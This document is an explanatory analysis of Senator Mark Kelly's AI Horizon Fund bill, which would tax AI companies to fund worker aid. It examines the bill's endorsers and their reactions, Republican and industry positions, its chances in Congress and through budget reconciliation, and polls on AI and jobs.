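Only the automation taxes would charge employers for replacing people. Kelly's bill would tax the company that sells the AI, and an employer that lays off staff would usually owe nothing extra. Unemployment insurance already works a little like a layoff tax, because states generally charge employers more when their former workers claim benefits. But if the AI Horizon Fund paid for the increase in benefits, that charge would stay the same, so employers would have no new reason to keep workers.

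## Who supports the bill, and how has it been received?

Unions, Arizona leaders and former officials from Democratic administrations have endorsed the bill. Republicans and the companies that would pay its taxes appear to have said little about it in public.

### What do the endorsers like?

Senator Mark Kelly published statements from supporters on the day he introduced the bill. The table groups the first seventeen people quoted by background.

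| Group | Supporters | What they praise |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers), Sean O'Brien (Teamsters), Karla Schumann (Teamsters Local 104), Jim McLaughlin (Local 99 of the food workers' union UFCW) | A voice for workers, apprenticeships, the tax on technology companies |
| Former federal officials | Gina Raimondo, Gene Sperling, Erika McEntarfer, Bharat Ramamurti, Mieke Eoyang | Help for workers generally; Sperling also praises the taxes, service jobs and unemployment benefits |
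| Civil rights and tribal leaders | Al Sharpton (National Action Network), Stephen Roe Lewis (Gila River Indian Community) | Training; Sharpton adds service jobs and the safety net |
| Arizona officials and universities | Attorney General Kris Mayes, Phoenix mayor Kate Gallego, Tucson mayor Regina Romero, Michael Crow (Arizona State University) | Payment by AI companies, training and education |
| Former technology executives | Jon Shirley (Microsoft), Jason Goldman (Twitter, later the White House) | Payment by the industry |

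The most popular idea, which seven of the seventeen support in some form, is that AI companies should pay. Only Sperling comments on how the taxes would work, and nobody in the group names the advertising tax or the tax on generated data. The statements are therefore good evidence of support for taxing the industry but weak evidence of support for Kelly's particular taxes. Sperling and Weingarten also support Representative Casar's rival tax.

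Six of the seventeen praise training or skills, but higher unemployment benefits get much less attention. Sperling wants benefits "substantial enough to support a worker's family" during a job search, and Sharpton welcomes a stronger safety net, but the others do not mention the benefits directly. Training may get more attention because unions and universities provide it themselves. It is also easier to defend in public than paying people who are out of work.

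Weingarten, O'Brien and Romero talk about giving workers a place "at the table", and McLaughlin thinks people deserve "a voice in what comes next". However, the bill may offer only seats for labor experts on the fund's council.

### Endorsements and polite welcomes

Sharpton and Schumann endorse the bill most clearly. Sharpton's organization wrote a full letter of support, and Schumann says her Teamsters local supports the bill. Shirley calls the bill "the right way to start" and McLaughlin calls it "a strong step forward", wording that leaves them free to ask for changes.

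Others are more reserved. Ramamurti, a former deputy director of the National Economic Council, finds "many good ideas" in the bill. McEntarfer thinks it is "good to see" policies that would soften AI's effects on workers. Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, applauds the legislation without discussing any part of it. She argues that the United States cannot win the global competition in AI if it leaves workers behind.

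Three of the statements mainly praise Kelly. Mayes thanks him for his leadership but does not mention the bill. Gallego appreciates his commitment to investing some of AI's profits in workers, and Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber official, praises his thoughtful approach. Treating all seventeen as equally committed would overstate the bill's support.

All five former officials served in Democratic administrations, as did Goldman. O'Brien has better connections with Republicans. He spoke at the Republican convention in 2024, and the Teamsters endorsed nobody for president that year. If any of these endorsements influences Republican senators, it will probably be O'Brien's.

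### Who also backed the 2025 roadmap?

Washington Examiner's *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents 'AI for America' roadmap* reported that nearly two dozen public figures supported Kelly's roadmap, and named six of them. Three of the six, Shirley, Crow and McLaughlin, have also backed the bill. The other three were Julie Su, acting labor secretary under President Biden; Suresh Garimella, president of the University of Arizona; and Claudia Ruiz of the Latino civil rights organization UnidosUS. It is unclear whether they support the bill too.

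It is just as hard to tell which supporters are new. Raimondo, Weingarten or O'Brien could have been among the roadmap supporters the article did not name. Goldman had at least discussed the roadmap in public, on a panel with Su and Crow, according to Hoodline's *Senator Mark Kelly Explores AI's Future with Experts at Arizona State University* (2025), a local news item written with AI assistance.

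Shirley's reasons for supporting Kelly's plan have changed along with the plan. In 2025, Shirley listed data centers' demand for electricity among the problems that "companies or the market" could not solve alone. The bill has no known electricity program, but Shirley evidently still supports Kelly without the earlier energy proposals. In 2026, he argued instead that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause.

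### Where is the AFL-CIO?

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, does not appear to have taken a position on the bill. The endorsers include Weingarten of the teachers' union and McLaughlin of the food workers' union, and both unions belong to the federation. The Teamsters left it in 2005. The Washington Examiner identified McLaughlin as president of the Arizona AFL-CIO, while Kelly's collection gives only his union post. He may hold both positions, so the omission does not show that the state federation withheld its support.

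Kelly had a good relationship with the AFL-CIO before the bill. He and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, urged the Trump administration to follow the federation's AI principles in making policy and buying technology, according to Kelly's *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the federation commended both men "for standing with workers".

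But the AFL-CIO's main public demands concern rules for AI. In a press release, its president, Liz Shuler, called for "common-sense guardrails" and wanted unions involved "now, not after the fact". The federation also signed a joint letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, which argues that federal AI legislation should be "a floor, not a ceiling", an approach that would let states pass stricter rules.

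Kelly's bill deals with taxes and aid for workers, so the AFL-CIO could support it and still consider it far from enough. The American Federation of Teachers seems to take roughly this view, since it both signed the letter and endorsed the bill.

### Senators, companies and business groups

A day after Kelly introduced the bill, it had no co-sponsors, not even Arizona's other senator, the Democrat Ruben Gallego, though senators can add their names later. Roll Call noted that Senator Sanders's plan for public ownership of AI companies also had no co-sponsors three months after its introduction.

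Some Republicans have worked with Kelly on less expensive ideas. Senators Banks and Young joined him in seeking better employment statistics, and Fitzpatrick joined him in supporting the AFL-CIO's principles. Neither effort would raise taxes, so this cooperation is little evidence of whether Republicans would accept the AI Horizon Fund.

Among Democrats, the bill's main obstacle so far seems to be competition from other plans. In June, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) attributed the proposals to "some progressives" and identified Senator Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the industry. Kelly and Senator Warner have reputations as moderates, so their bills suggest that the idea has spread beyond the party's left. But in October, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer put his name to Senator Wyden's plan for workers rather than Kelly's.

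Schumer's choice does not mean he opposes Kelly's bill, since Wyden's plan also strengthens unemployment insurance and a senator can support both. Kelly has some contact with the Senate Finance Committee, which handles taxes. Rachael Kauss, a tax adviser to the committee, was due to join a panel after Kelly's talk at Georgetown University on 2 December, according to the invitation from the Economic Dignity Lab and Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

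No current executive of a large AI company is among the first seventeen endorsers, not even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has suggested a tax on AI revenue. Shirley stepped down as Microsoft's president in 1990, so his support is little evidence of the company's current view. Companies may prefer to wait, because publicly opposing help for displaced workers would look bad and a bill without co-sponsors poses little immediate threat.

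The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, which represents internet companies, sued to stop Maryland's digital advertising tax. They would probably fight a federal version if it started to advance, whether or not they have commented on it so far.

Roll Call's article on the bill quoted no Republicans. President Trump has his own "worker-first AI agenda", announced in July 2025. The Washington Examiner reported that his policies include building data centers quickly and producing more energy, including from coal. Republicans who share that approach could argue that faster growth will help workers more than new taxes on the companies creating that growth. Kelly would answer that growth alone does not help people who have lost their jobs pay their rent.

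### What did the press and outside experts make of it?

Early news coverage mostly explained the bill. The Phoenix reporter O'Sullivan relied heavily on Kelly's words. The self-described liberal Blog for Arizona presented his speech as a call for AI "that Helps the American People". Roll Call was more detached and discussed the bill alongside the Sanders plan. The tax columnist Leahey criticized the bill, mainly for how it measures AI usage.

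Heather Boushey wrote sympathetically about the bill for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, presenting it as a way to help families through the disruption AI will cause. Boushey co-founded the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which hosted Kelly's Georgetown talk together with Sperling's Economic Dignity Lab. Much of the friendly expert reaction thus comes from a fairly small circle of economists who served in Democratic administrations. Their agreement is less informative than the same praise from unconnected experts would be, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

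The Georgetown panel's invited speakers included two who may have offered more skeptical views. Harry Holzer co-wrote the 2013 study that found federal training did not raise the earnings of dislocated workers. Portia Wu is Maryland's labor secretary, and her department runs the state's unemployment insurance and would have to implement a new benefit.

Sperling was also due to present his own plan, written with Jacob Leibenluft of the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. It appears to be *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which the center published in November 2026. In its summary, the paper argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is "no excuse" for failing to help workers now. Kelly makes the same case, but Sperling, though a strong supporter of the bill, may want Congress to combine the two plans or choose different details.

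### Is the bill part of a presidential campaign?

Roll Call linked the bill to Kelly's possible presidential run in 2028 and to the Democrats' search for a position on AI "ahead of the midterms and beyond". The timing fits, since Kelly announced the bill six weeks before the November elections. Weingarten, O'Brien and Sharpton also lead national organizations whose support Democratic presidential candidates usually want.

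Kelly has kept talking about the subject since the elections. At Georgetown he argued that for people who lose their jobs and cannot feed their children, "almost nothing else matters", according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. His opinion article *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026), published by Time magazine on 4 December, argues that the goal of any AI race must be economic opportunity for all Americans. This message would suit a national candidate, because it lets him support American leadership in AI while criticizing how the industry shares its gains.

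There are also more ordinary explanations. Kelly had been working on the AI Horizon Fund for at least a year, and seven of the first seventeen endorsers are from Arizona. His Senate term ends in January 2029, so he will face Arizona voters in 2028 anyway if he wants another. A bill promising training and higher benefits would be useful in either campaign, and Arizona's unemployment benefits are among the lowest in the country.

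The bill's endorsers have not committed to supporting Kelly as a candidate. Raimondo said in 2025 that she was considering her own presidential run. Unions may want more from him than this bill. Shuler said that any candidate who seeks working people's support must stand with them on AI guardrails, but taxing AI companies would not stop employers from using AI to monitor or dismiss staff.

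## Could the bill become law?

The bill has almost no chance of passing before it lapses on 3 January 2027, when the 119th Congress ends. Democrats will control both chambers after that, so a new version could get a hearing and perhaps a vote. But President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda, and they will not have enough votes to override a veto.

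### Where the bill stands

Kelly's bill does not appear to have advanced since he introduced it. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a hearing, a committee vote, a new co-sponsor or a companion bill in the House. The Congressional Research Service routinely summarizes bills, so its analysis of this one, which Targeted News Service reported in October, is not evidence of progress. Members of Congress spent much of October campaigning, and Republicans decide what comes to a vote until the new Congress meets.

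Kelly will probably reintroduce the bill, though he does not seem to have announced a plan to do so. He was still promoting its ideas in December, and reintroducing a bill takes little effort. It would also let him answer criticism, for instance by changing how the AI-usage tax measures data or capping unemployment benefits for high earners.

### What did the midterms change?

Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to take the Senate. They won Republican-held seats in Iowa, Kansas, Texas, South Carolina, Ohio and North Carolina, among others, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). They will have a 56 to 44 majority, according to CNA's *US Senate Democrats reelect Schumer; leader vows 'economic populism'* (2026). They needed a net gain of three seats to take the House, and Miller (2026) reported in *Balance of power latest*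 the day after the election that they had won a majority there too.

Democrats will therefore chair the committees and schedule the votes in both chambers. Chuck Schumer will be the Senate majority leader after defeating Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, a challenger from the party's left, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Schumer has promised "economic populism," which sounds favorable to a tax on large technology companies, but the worker plan he has put his name to is Senator Wyden's.

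AI taxes will also have to compete with other priorities. House Democratic leaders want to start with health care and ending the war in Iran, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found that the two chambers already had dozens of AI bills ten days before Kelly added his. Democrats also can't easily claim that voters asked for an AI tax, because PBS News attributed the election result to frustration over high prices, the war and government corruption.

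### From committee to the president's desk

The first obstacle is the Finance Committee, whose Republican chairman, Mike Crapo of Idaho, has had no reason to take up Kelly's bill. Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace Crapo in January, but he has his own plan to promote. Kelly may do best by persuading Wyden to add the service jobs, or one of the three taxes, to that plan.

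Opponents can block most bills in the Senate by prolonging debate, which takes 60 votes to end. Even if all 56 members of the Democratic majority supported Kelly's bill, he would need four Republicans. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but they would gain little while Trump can veto the bills they pass.

The Constitution also requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House. If the Senate passed Kelly's proposal as a Senate bill, the House could send it back without considering it. Senators usually avoid this by taking a tax bill the House has already passed and replacing its text with their own. They did this with the Affordable Care Act, which began as a House bill about tax credits for military homebuyers.

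Kelly's lawyers might argue that the requirement doesn't apply. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a law is not a revenue bill if it creates a particular program and raises money to support it. The AI Horizon Fund's taxes arguably fit that description. But the House decides for itself which bills to return, and it guards this power closely. Finding a House bill and adding the proposal as an amendment would be much simpler than disputing whether the requirement applies.

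Finally, the president would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override a veto. An override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Senate Democrats would need 11 Republican votes. No party has held 290 House seats since the 1970s, so House Democrats would need Republican votes too.

### Would Trump or other Republicans accept an AI tax?

The White House does not appear to have commented on Kelly's bill, but Trump's record suggests he would oppose it. The tax law he signed in July 2025 lets companies write off equipment immediately, which benefits those building AI data centers. He has also fought other countries' digital services taxes. He has a personal quarrel with Kelly as well. In November 2025 he accused Kelly and five other Democrats of sedition after they made a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders.

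Trump has, however, supported some deals that give the government a share of a technology company's revenue or ownership. In August 2025 his administration negotiated a 15 percent share of Nvidia's revenue from certain chip sales to China and took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. He might accept a payment he negotiated himself more readily than a tax written by Kelly, a possible Democratic candidate for president.

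Republicans in Congress disagree about taxing AI. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of the industry, told Roll Call in June 2026 that the general idea of taxing AI companies was "not bad". Kelly introduced his bill three months later. Hawley also wanted working people to have a say in how employers adopt AI and whether data centers come to their towns, and to be protected from higher electricity rates. Restoring the electricity proposals from Kelly's 2025 roadmap might make the bill more attractive to Hawley.

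In the same article, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a co-chair of the Senate's AI caucus, made the usual Republican case against a tax. He argued that taxing AI would slow its development or push it abroad, and that he would rather have decisions about the technology made in the United States than in China. Taxing AI based on where its users are would largely address the concern about companies moving abroad, but not the one about slower development.

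Some conservatives want to rule out such taxes. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, writes model bills for states to copy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* would bar states from taxing computing power or treating income from AI differently from other income. It also urges Congress to prohibit federal taxes that discriminate against AI. Such a ban would conflict with Kelly's AI-usage tax and probably with his excess-profits tax. It might still allow his advertising tax, which is not specific to AI.

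Hawley is therefore the only Republican senator known to have spoken favorably of the idea, and Kelly would need at least three more.

Republicans would have less reason to resist an AI tax if more technology companies came to prefer a modest, predictable one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned other billionaires that if they don't support a good version of an AI tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob", Roll Call reported. So far few other executives have gone that far.

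### Could budget reconciliation carry the bill?

Democrats would not need Republican votes if they used budget reconciliation. The two chambers first agree on a budget resolution, which tells committees how much to change taxes or spending and does not need the president's approval. The committees then write a bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority after no more than 20 hours of debate. Republicans passed Trump's 2025 tax law this way. With 56 seats, Democrats could lose the votes of five of their own senators and still pass a bill.

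The president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other. Bill Clinton vetoed three and Barack Obama one. Before 2029, Democrats could use reconciliation to show voters what they would do, or in negotiations with Trump. It would be a realistic way to enact the whole bill only if they won the presidency in 2028 and kept both chambers of Congress.

Even then, parts of the bill might be removed. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on these objections, and the Senate needs 60 votes to set the rule aside.

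The taxes would almost certainly qualify for reconciliation. So would higher unemployment benefits paid by the fund, because Congress used reconciliation in 2021 to pay unemployed workers an extra $300 a week. The parliamentarian advised against including a $15 minimum wage in that same bill, judging its budget effects incidental. The fund's council is less likely to qualify, since a council that only gives advice has little effect on spending. If the bill requires employers to consult workers about AI, Congress would probably have to remove that requirement.

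The Byrd rule also restricts spending that adds to deficits after the period the budget resolution covers, usually ten years. The rule applies separately to each title, or main division, of the bill, and each committee normally writes its own title. Suppose that in the eleventh year the taxes raise $40 billion, unemployment benefits cost $30 billion, and grants for training and service jobs cost $10 billion. The bill as a whole would break even, but the Finance Committee's title, containing the taxes and benefits, would have a $10 billion surplus, and the labor committee's title, containing the grants, would be $10 billion short. A senator could then object to the grants. Democrats could avoid this by ending the grants after ten years, though a later Congress would have to renew them.

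Senators can still remove a provision that survives the Byrd rule, because they can offer an almost unlimited number of amendments on the floor. The 2025 bill originally contained a section that would have pressured states not to regulate AI by attaching conditions to federal money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved to strike it, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Senators could strike an unpopular AI tax the same way if a few Democrats joined the Republicans.

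### Could parts of the bill pass sooner?

Kelly could try to attach some of his proposals to a broader AI law. One candidate is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It begins with the governance of frontier AI, the most capable models (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). In June it was still a discussion draft with no bill number or committee, so it will also have to start over in the new Congress.

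Provisions on AI statistics or an advisory council would fit the draft's subject better than taxes would. Adding a tax would bring in the House Ways and Means Committee and give Republicans a new reason to vote no. A larger bargain is possible. Many technology companies want one set of national rules to replace differing state laws, and Democrats could demand money for workers in return. But some unions, including backers of Kelly's bill, want states to remain free to pass stricter rules and might reject that trade.

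Kelly could also try to add his bill to the defense bill, because Congress passes one every year and he sits on the Armed Services Committee. But this can be difficult. The Future of AI Innovation Act had sponsors from both parties, broad industry support and the Commerce Committee's approval in 2024. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), it still failed to get into the defense bill after a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, objected. Kelly's bill would meet far more resistance because it includes three new taxes, while the earlier bill would have supported research and contests for scientists.

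Separate bills for some of the programs have better prospects. In April 2025, Trump set a goal of more than a million new apprentices a year, and his 2025 tax law extended federal Pell Grants to job-training courses as short as eight weeks. He would be harder to persuade to support service jobs, since his administration canceled nearly $400 million of AmeriCorps grants in 2025 and proposed closing the agency.

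| Part of the bill | Could reconciliation carry it? | Chance of Republican support before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Three taxes | Yes | Low, though Hawley is open to the general idea |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Yes, if the fund pays | Low in normal times, better in a recession |
| Apprenticeships and training | Yes, probably for a limited period | Fairly good without the taxes |
| Paid service jobs | Yes, probably for a limited period | Low |
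| Small-business support | Yes, probably for a limited period | Moderate |
| Council | Doubtful | Depends on the bill that contains it |

A sudden rise in unemployment could make Congress more likely to pass the bill's benefits. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for the relief law that created the $600 supplement, and Trump signed it. But Congress borrowed the money, and would probably borrow again, because lawmakers are reluctant to raise taxes in a recession. Kelly might then get a temporary version of his most expensive program without the taxes he designed to pay for it.

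There was less sense of emergency in mid-2026. Roll Call reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he once feared looked less likely. Andrew Lautz, then director of tax policy at the Bipartisan Policy Center, cautioned that nobody yet knew whether AI would be the broadest disruption since the World Wide Web. Many senators may prefer to wait, which would make them more likely to support cheap bills that collect information than a bill that creates a permanent fund.

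### What do polls say?

Americans worry more about AI's effect on jobs in general than about losing their own. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 71 percent said they were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. In August 2026, 27 percent of workers told Gallup they worried that technology would make their own job obsolete in the near future, up from 22 percent in 2023 and 15 percent in 2021. Roll Call notes that this concern was particularly common among younger workers.

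Roll Call does not give the size of Gallup's 2026 sample. If Gallup interviewed about 500 workers, the margin of error would be at least four percentage points, so the rise since 2023 could be partly chance. The rise since 2021 is too large for that. Gallup's question covers all technology, including industrial robots, while Kelly's bill deals only with AI.

People who fear job losses do not necessarily support a tax. A Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults in early 2025 found that 63 percent wanted higher tax rates on large businesses and corporations. This suggests that many people would be receptive to Kelly's argument that the largest companies should pay, but Pew did not ask about AI companies or mention how a tax might affect prices.

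Poll results on the bill could depend heavily on how the question is worded. A group campaigning for AI taxes might ask whether companies that profit from AI should help the workers it displaces, and most people would probably say yes. An industry group might ask about a tax that raises the price of AI services and helps China catch up. Both descriptions of Kelly's bill are partly plausible, so a poll from either side would be a poor guide to how voters would react after hearing the other side's description.
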